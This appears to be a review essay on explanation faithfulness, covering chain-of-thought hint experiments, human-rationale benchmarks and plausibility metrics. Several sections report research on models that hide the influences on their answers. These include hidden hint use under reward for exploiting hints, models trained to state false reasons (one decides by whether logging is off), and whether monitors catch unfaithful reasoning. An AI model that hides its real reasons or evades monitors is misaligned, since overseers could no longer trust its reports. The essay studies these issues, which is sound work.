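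Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

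Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied openly on the hint. Young also scored the same reasoning in another way, by searching for telltale wording and passing only the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models:

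| What the hint claimed | Hint acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the wording search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
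| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two scores differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. If the reasoning mentions that opinion and then derives the same answer from first principles, the wording search counts it as acknowledging the hint. A judge may not count it, having decided that the reasoning presents the derivation as the real reason for the answer. The percentages therefore depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint.

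Measured faithfulness also varies greatly between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. No single percentage from these experiments can describe how faithful language models are in general.

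Models mentioned the hint far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the influenced reasoning mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question seldom explains how the answer was reached. Either way, users who see only the final answer would usually not find out about the hint.

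A hint doesn't always cause the change of answer that follows it, because language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected problems that a model got wrong at first but right after a hint towards the correct answer. The model solved 59% of them when it tried again without the hint. Such coincidences should be rarer in Young's experiment, where the hints pointed to random wrong options and the settings kept the output as repeatable as possible. But Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the experiment doesn't measure how many answers would have changed anyway.

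Researchers also disagree about what it shows when a model's reasoning leaves out a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. If a hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same, the hint must have influenced the answer directly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that the model may leave the hint out because it has too little room to write down everything that influenced it.

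This objection is fair if the question is whether the stated steps contributed to the answer. But someone who wants to know why the answer changed still needs to hear about the hint, even if the model left it out only for lack of space.

Hints that point to the right answer matter most for benchmarks of human rationales. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A benchmark that scores only correct answers would include the answers that depended most on helpful hints. The model's reasoning for those answers could match a human rationale almost perfectly, with neither mentioning the hint.

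In these experiments, researchers plant an artificial cue and look only for that cue. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to evidence of unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue. For example, a model may answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and again when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving an argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may have written both to fit an answer that had another cause.

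### Models trained to give false reasons

In a hint experiment, researchers know about one influence on the answer, but not the rest of the model's reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to follow a complete rule that the researchers had chosen. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. The rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of those fields.

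They trained 720 versions of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and kept only those that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples. Some versions learned to give the true rule as their reason, others learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields, and a third group learned only to answer. A model in the false-reason group might decide by whether logging is switched off, but explain that it said yes because a tool was available.

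Zhong and colleagues tested how well the rule could be recovered by giving a second language model ten of the first model's decisions and asking it to infer the rule. A third model then used the inferred rule to predict the remaining 90 decisions. In some tests, the second model also received the first model's stated reasons or the results of an interpretability method, such as gradients or RelP, a related method that also traces relevance back through the network.

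| Information besides the ten decisions | Model gives true reasons | Model not trained to give reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

These are the shares of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about two percentage points. True reasons helped more than any internal method. False reasons may have made the predictions slightly worse, though the drop is within the margin of error.

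The harm is clearer when we look at whether the inferred rule mentioned the right fields. For models that gave false reasons, the F1 score for the fields was 64.2% without any extra information, 56.2% with the stated reasons and 75.6% with RelP. The ten decisions probably limited the harm, because they would often have contradicted the false rule.

Zhong and colleagues also show why an internal method may add nothing when a model explains itself well. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the ten known decisions, V the stated reason and W the output of the internal method. The most that W can add to the accuracy of the best possible predictions is

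√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. If V states the whole rule, I is zero and so is the possible gain. A study that credits an internal method with discovering a model's reasons should therefore check whether simply asking would have worked.

Most of the internal methods did little better than the ten decisions alone, even when the stated reasons were missing or false. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods' scores mainly reflected which field was involved, whereas gradient and RelP scores depended much more on whether the field was in the rule. The gradient finding agrees with the good results for gradients in some tests with planted words, but the setting was again narrow, with clearly labeled fields, short rules and a small model. The study also can't show how often ordinary models give false reasons, because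 the researchers trained these models to do so.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests are poorly suited to self-explanations. They call these explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and criticise how researchers measure both qualities.

Herrewijnen and colleagues' first complaint about plausibility tests is that they ignore the expertise of the person judging the explanation. A patient may find a medical explanation convincing because it uses technical terms, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong. They therefore want researchers to record who judges an explanation and to assess plausibility separately for experts and other users.

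Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to treating one human explanation as the standard. As with the film and commonsense annotations, people can give different good reasons for the same label, and in tasks such as detecting hate speech they may also disagree about the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose accepting several valid explanations and asking experts to help choose the measure. Accepting several explanations would reduce the penalty for valid evidence that annotators hadn't marked, but it could also make it easier for a model to get a high score with a reason it hadn't used.

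Herrewijnen and colleagues question faithfulness tests that change the input and observe the output. The same model may give different answers on different runs, and a missing comma can change its answer. The model may also keep predicting a sentiment after someone deletes every word that expresses it, perhaps by relying on what it learned in training. They consider this a sign that an explanation naming the deleted words was unfaithful, but redundant evidence could also leave the answer unchanged. Repeating each test would address random variation but not redundancy.

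Their main proposal is to judge self-explanations by actionability, which means how well they help people make decisions and act on them. They suggest three uses:

- A language model could translate the output of a more technical explanation method into plain language. Something would have to check the translation, because the model might add or omit causes.
- It could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor.
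- Several models could argue for different positions, so that a group considers more points before it decides.

Experiments could then compare people's accuracy, confidence and workload with and without the explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues have not run such experiments. Faithfulness matters more in some of their examples than in others. A doctor can check an argument about a patient against the patient's scans and test results, whatever the model's real reasons were. An auditor who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs the real reasons. The paper's claim that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" is true for the auditor but too strong for the doctor.

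### Predicting what the model will do

The best reply to these doubts is that a model's stated reasons help predict its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

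The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the result is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the results ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did slightly better. For the GPT-5 family, the average result was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, and the difference was smaller in the other four families. Another model's explanation therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference is evidence that self-explanations contain some information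 about the model that other models lack, but most of their value seems to come from sensible reasons that any capable model could have written.

Some explanations misled all five predictors, in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and between 6% and 9% for larger ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. Many people would accept that reason, but it didn't determine the answer, because the model chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

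Mayne and colleagues expect hint experiments to become less informative because newer models follow misleading cues less often. However, the models in Young's study still changed their answers to match the hint in 20% to 45% of runs on average. Mayne and colleagues' own test avoids this problem, but it used language models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also included people, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

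A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. This is harder than predicting an average answer because the monitor has to catch rare cases. Mayne and colleagues also tested models that had no clear incentive to mislead. Chain of thought may still help a monitor if the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful under that condition.

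*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested the idea on eleven models, using questions they could already answer correctly. With simple hints, every model sometimes followed the hint without mentioning it, though some did so about ten times as often as others. With hints that took some working out, the rate of unmentioned hint-following was rarely higher than the rate at which models gave the same answer without a hint. Qwen3.5-122B was the clear exception, with a difference of 17 percentage points. A monitor reading the reasoning of most of these models could therefore expect to see the steps of a complicated scheme, but might see no trace of a simple hint that had changed the answer.

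## What is agreement with human rationales good for?

Agreement with human rationales might be useful even though it doesn't measure faithfulness. Researchers have used it to check whether models rely on the right evidence, to train models, and to judge whether explanations will help the people who read them.

### Checking the model

Suppose a hospital has tested a heat map method by hiding parts of its X-rays and found that the method accurately shows what its model depends on. If the heat maps then mostly fall outside the regions that radiologists marked, the mismatch is unlikely to come from the method. The model is probably using something else, and the hospital can look at the maps to see what. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that comparing explanations with human intuition invites confirmation bias, but still considers the comparison useful for debugging.

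Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) found evidence in *VISFIS* that this check works only if the explanations are faithful. They studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. An object detector first draws boxes around the objects, and an explanation gives each box an importance score. Most of their analysis used computer-generated scenes from CLEVR-XAI, with the relevant objects as the reference.

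They sorted about four million predictions by how faithful their explanations were, as measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation matched the reference best and about 12.5% when it matched worst. Among the least faithful, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy.

In that experiment, low agreement mostly accompanied wrong answers. A benchmark's gold labels already expose those, so it would be more useful to find right answers that depend on a shortcut. These matter because the shortcut may stop working on new data. Ying and colleagues therefore also tested whether "right for the right reasons" metrics can predict a model's accuracy on data unlike its training data. Their metrics use the reference marks to test the model's behaviour directly:

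- Sufficiency is the model's accuracy when it sees only the marked boxes.
- Invariance is how often its answer stays the same when random unmarked boxes are added to the marked ones.
- Uncertainty is the average probability it gives its answer when it sees only unmarked boxes. Lower is better, because those boxes should not support any answer.

To create shifted data, the researchers grouped questions by their opening words and divided each group unevenly between two sets. A model that had learned from one set which answers usually follow which wording would do worse on the other. They tried to predict each model's accuracy on the shifted data from its results on ordinary test data. They fitted the predictor on 90 models, tested it on 10 others, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits of the models.

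| Results on ordinary test data used for the prediction | Correlation with accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.333 |
| Invariance | 0.157 |
| Uncertainty | 0.021 |
| Accuracy | 0.863 |
| Accuracy and all three metrics | 0.852 |
| Accuracy, agreement with the reference, and faithfulness | 0.861 |
| Accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Once the researchers knew a model's ordinary accuracy, neither the three metrics nor the agreement score improved the prediction. The metrics gave similar results on two other datasets and with a second type of model.

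One reason may be that the metrics partly measure how well a model handles missing boxes. When Ying and colleagues hid random boxes during training, without reference marks, sufficiency rose from 48.8% to 73.6%. Training on only the marked boxes raised it to 76.9%, which is not much higher. A model never trained on pictures with missing boxes may fail this test even if it uses the right boxes in complete pictures.

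Ordinary accuracy also predicted accuracy on shifted data so well here that other measures had little to add, but it doesn't always. The newsgroup classifier that did better on held-back posts did worse on web pages, and most people who saw explanations recognised it as the worse one. Ying and colleagues' results are a good reason not to routinely use agreement to predict how a model will perform elsewhere, but a weaker reason not to inspect explanations when someone suspects a shortcut.

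### Training on human rationales

A label tells a model which answer is right, and a rationale can also tell it where to look. The usual way to train on both is the one that Baniecki and colleagues used on their X-ray networks, which adds an explanation loss to the classification loss. The explanation loss grows as the model's explanation departs from the human rationale. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, compared several versions that use attention weights as the explanation. One is the mean squared error

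(1/n) × Σ (aₜ − hₜ)²

where n is the number of words, aₜ is the attention on word t, and hₜ is a target derived from the annotator's marks. Attention weights sum to 1, so the targets must too. A common conversion gives each of the five marked words in the invented film review a target of e/(5e + 10), or about 0.115, and each of the other ten a target of 1/(5e + 10), or about 0.042. If the model puts 0.30 of its attention on "film", the loss rises, and the next training step tends to reduce that attention. The same happens with "but" in a review where nobody marked it, so this training can discourage valid evidence as well as shortcuts.

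Training can also lower the explanation loss without changing how the model makes its predictions, if the explanations don't accurately reflect that process. Better agreement with human rationales after training is therefore weak evidence that the training worked. Accuracy on data where the shortcut fails is a better test.

Ying and colleagues passed this test with a method called VisFIS. Besides teaching the model the labels, it trains the model to answer from the marked boxes alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unmarked boxes, to give unmarked boxes no importance, and to match its importance scores to the reference. The table shows accuracy on the shifted data:

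| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Labels, with random boxes hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

The last row, which tests random marks, is an important control. Earlier researchers had found that similar methods for answering questions about images worked just as well with random marks, which suggested that the human marks contributed nothing. With VisFIS, random marks made the models worse, so the gains must have come from the content of the human marks.

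The gain was smallest on VQA-HAT, where people marked the evidence by sharpening parts of a blurred photograph with a mouse. The marks for the other two datasets came from the programs that generated the questions, combined with records of the objects in each picture. VQA-HAT also has the fewest training questions, so the quality of the human marks may not be the reason for the smaller gain.

On CLEVR-XAI, choosing between models by their agreement with the reference would have rejected the most accurate one. Of the three kinds of model compared, those trained with VisFIS had the highest accuracy on shifted data, at 43.8%, but the rank correlation between their importance scores and the reference was 0.23, compared with 0.29 for models trained only on labels. Training that added only the alignment term raised the correlation to 0.37, but accuracy on shifted data was 41.6%.

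Ying and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps by making faithful explanations more plausible, and that plausibility alone is not enough. This makes sense because moving an unfaithful explanation onto the right boxes doesn't necessarily change which boxes the model uses. They base their conclusion on the four million predictions, in which agreement predicted accuracy only when explanations were faithful, but they acknowledge that this pattern doesn't prove a causal link.

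Herrewijnen and colleagues tested the idea on text by training BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, to classify film reviews, detect hate speech and identify a writer's stance on a topic. For comparison, they trained models to attend to as many randomly chosen words as humans had marked, avoiding the marked words where possible. Training on human rationales improved accuracy, mostly when the models had only 100 or 200 training examples, but training on random words often helped just as much.

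The researchers suspected that both kinds of training add noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that memorising was the only way to do well on the training data. BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps without the attention loss, but not with it, whether the targets came from people or from random words.

They also explained the models with SHAP, which estimates each word's average contribution to the output. Training on human rationales brought the models' attention closer to the words people had marked, but it did not do the same for the SHAP explanations. Either the training had barely changed how the models made decisions, or SHAP had missed the change.

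A planted shortcut gave clearer results. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed. The table shows BERT's F1 scores with the mean squared error loss, with unaltered reviews first and reversed punctuation second:

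| Training | 25% of reviews changed | 50% changed | 75% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 |
| Human rationales | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.01 |
| Random words | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |

Here human rationales helped more than random words. When three quarters of the training reviews contained the shortcut, they raised the score on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83. But the models still relied on the shortcut. Even the best result on the reversed reviews, 0.27, was below the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing, which means that BERT usually followed the punctuation. The benefit also depended on the loss function. For DeBERTa, human rationales did better than random words with some losses but made no difference with mean squared error.

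SHAP's agreement with the human rationales did not reflect this improvement either. One reason may be that the agreement score measured how often a marked word ranked above an unmarked one. Punctuation makes up a small part of a long review, so a model could rely on it much less without changing the score much.

Some researchers train models on reasons written as sentences instead of highlights. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six language models to give a label and then a reason. Since the reason came after the label, any benefit had to come from what the model learned during training. They tested the models on HANS and other examples where common shortcuts give the wrong answer.

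For sentence pairs, learning to write reasons made most of the models more robust with few training examples but tended to make them less robust with many. With 1,000 examples, it raised the BART-large model's accuracy from 73.8% to about 75.9% on pairs where spurious features pointed to the wrong label. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the reasons so they no longer matched the examples, accuracy fell to about 71.3%. The content of the reasons therefore seems to have mattered, although the differences are not much larger than their margins of error.

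On commonsense questions, explanations of why the correct answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard examples by 2.2 percentage points, but explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points. These results may not hold for today's systems, because the largest model in the study had 774 million parameters, far fewer than current models have, and larger models in the same family generally benefited more.

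Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, give two reasons why adding an explanation loss often fails. The explanation may not accurately reflect what the model uses, and the added loss may push the model's internal numbers in the opposite direction from the original loss, so that the two partly cancel out.

Their own method avoids both problems by alternating between two steps, neither of which uses an attribution method. It first trains an image classifier on the labels as usual. It then shows the network only the marked part of each picture, records the network's internal representation of that part, and adjusts a single added layer so that the representation of the whole picture becomes more like that of the marked part.

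In one experiment, the researchers drew foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, and gave both rectangular bodies. They trained classifiers on 50 drawings and tested them on the heads alone. Training on labels gave 58.7% accuracy, a method that penalises gradients gave 61.6%, and the researchers' own method gave 77.2%. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. Their method also did best when they added coloured or plain squares to the training pictures as shortcuts and tested on pictures without the squares.

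The experiments used two sets of simple drawings and one set of photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. In all three, the marked part of each picture is enough to determine the label. The part to mark was obvious in the drawings, but for the birds the researchers relied on a bird-watching website. Tao and Shokri report that explanations reduced the number of images needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of at least three, and sometimes ten. At the prices they quote, a label costs 1.2 cents and a box around the evidence 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs four times as much as an image with only a label. Marking the evidence would therefore save money only if it cut the number of images by more than a factor of four, though it could also be worthwhile when more images are unavailable, as with a rare disease.

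You can train a model on human rationales without assuming that it already uses the marked evidence. But after that training, the model's agreement with the rationales is no longer an independent check, because it was trained to agree.

### Helping the people who use a model

A faithful heat map is of little use to a doctor who can't make sense of it. Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility among the goals of an explanation because it helps people accept and interpret the result. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and favours explanations that make sense in the user's situation over exact accounts of the computation, while acknowledging that such explanations may be inaccurate. It bases this on interviews with people who wanted concrete examples and explanations linked to the care they were providing. None asked how the algorithm worked, and they couldn't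 understand technical explanations even when these were correct.

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should not use plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They accept that a plausible explanation makes people more likely to trust a prediction, but object that it does so whether or not the prediction is right.

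They support this with a mathematical argument about people who can either accept a model's answer or use their own. Suppose the model is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h, and the person accepts the model's answer with probability q. If acceptance has nothing to do with who is right, their combined accuracy is

q × a + (1 − q) × h

This is a weighted average of a and h, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With a = 0.8, h = 0.7 and q = 0.9, for example, it is 0.79, slightly less than the 0.8 the person would get by leaving the decision to the model.

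Now suppose the explanations look less convincing when the model is wrong, so the person accepts 90% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. If the person's own answers are right 70% of the time in both cases, combined accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.86

The person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. If a new method made every explanation convincing, the person would accept nearly every prediction, and accuracy would fall back to about 0.80. Jin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should be plausible when the prediction is right and implausible when it is wrong.

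Jin and colleagues tested the link between plausibility and trust with data from 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours from scans with the help of a model. The surgeons rated how closely each heat map matched their clinical judgment, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it didn't. However, a surgeon who already agreed with the model might have rated its heat map more generously. The researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was, but not for each surgeon's first opinion.

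In another analysis, they compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations (plausible explanations of wrong predictions). This is partly arithmetic, since a method that makes all explanations more plausible also makes explanations of mistakes more plausible. But their point is that a benchmark based on average agreement rewards such a method.

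Experiments with users support some of these concerns. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations increased blind trust in a model instead of helping people decide when to rely on it. It suggests that a model could also give reasons why its answer might be wrong. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of such experiments, describes one in which people without training preferred visual explanations but did significantly worse with them. Requests made in interviews may therefore be a poor guide to what helps people.

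Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, 2021) directly tested whether agreement scores predict how well people judge a classifier's labels. They showed 320 people photographs, each with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heat map or the three most similar training photographs that had the same label. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, from extremal perturbation (which searches for the pixels that make the classifier most confident), or from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier.

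One group judged photographs from ImageNet, and another judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. In both cases, a third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had adversarial alterations that made the classifier wrong. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly:

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
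| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. On the dog images, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than those who saw neither.

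Heat maps were more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the others to match how often each type occurs in ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a heat map. But maps from the object-finding program also helped, and they contained no information about the classifier. They may simply have directed people's attention to the object.

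The researchers then compared people's performance with the pointing game, IoU and a similar test based on boxes that people had drawn around the objects. All three correlated poorly with performance. This is strong evidence against assuming that a method with a better score will help users more, but the study covered only two attribution methods. The researchers also calculated the scores only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the result doesn't show whether agreement predicts how well a heat map helps people catch mistakes.

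Defenders of plausibility rightly say that users need explanations they can understand, but an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises bees by the flowers around them. A heat map over the flowers might puzzle people, but if a caption said that the classifier had relied on the flowers, they would understand the decision and see that its reason was bad. The explanation would still get a low agreement score, because people would mark the bee as the evidence.

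*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes a middle position. It says explanations should ideally be both faithful and plausible, but warns that plausible, unfaithful ones can deceive people about how a model works. This is reasonable as long as explanations are made plausible by expressing the model's reasons more clearly. If the model's reasons are bad, a faithful explanation should not look convincing.

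Jin and colleagues would still measure plausibility, but as a step towards testing whether explanations help people with a particular task. If the task is to catch wrong predictions, the useful measure is how strongly an explanation's plausibility correlates with whether the prediction is correct. In their earlier work on brain tumour scans, this correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 explanation methods. They regard experiments with users as the best test, and calculations like this one as a first step that takes fewer resources.

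### What a benchmark could report

An agreement score means more when readers know what score to expect by chance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested attention weights on reviews with random labels. The researchers changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only these words predicted the label. The model reached over 97% accuracy, but only 8.6% of its attention was on these words. They made up 7.9% of the text, so the attention weights were barely better than picking words at random.

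A benchmark should also report scores for explanations that don't depend on the trained model, such as the object-finding maps of Nguyen and colleagues or the same method applied to an untrained model.

Reporting precision and recall separately makes a mismatch easier to investigate, because the two kinds of error call for different checks and token F1 combines them. In the invented film review, the method lost precision by choosing "film" and lost recall by missing "are" and "drags".

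To check the lost precision, a researcher can replace "film" with "movie". If the model's probability for "positive" falls, the method was right to highlight the word, and precision was lower because the model relies on a shortcut. If the probability doesn't change, the method probably made a mistake. To check the lost recall, the researcher can change "never drags" to "often drags". If the output hardly changes, the method may have been right to leave out "drags", or the other praise could be enough to keep the answer positive.

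Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of reviews, but benchmark developers could do it for a random sample and report how many unmarked words were shortcuts, how many were valid evidence, and how many made no difference to the model. For images, they could report the results of the hiding test that Lotfinia and colleagues used on chest X-rays.

Results for right and wrong predictions should also be reported separately. Suppose two methods have an average IoU of 0.50 on a test set where the model is right 80% of the time. The first scores 0.50 on both right and wrong predictions, while the second scores 0.60 on the right ones and 0.10 on the wrong ones. The overall average doesn't show this difference, and neither does a benchmark that leaves out wrong predictions. If the human marks show the evidence for the gold label, the second method's explanations could help a user notice mistakes,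 while the first method's would look equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong.

Finally, a benchmark report should give the annotators' instructions, whether the model was trained on the annotations, and how well two annotators agree on the same items. An IoU of 0.50 is poor if annotators reach 0.90 with each other, but leaves little room for meaningful improvement if they reach only 0.55.
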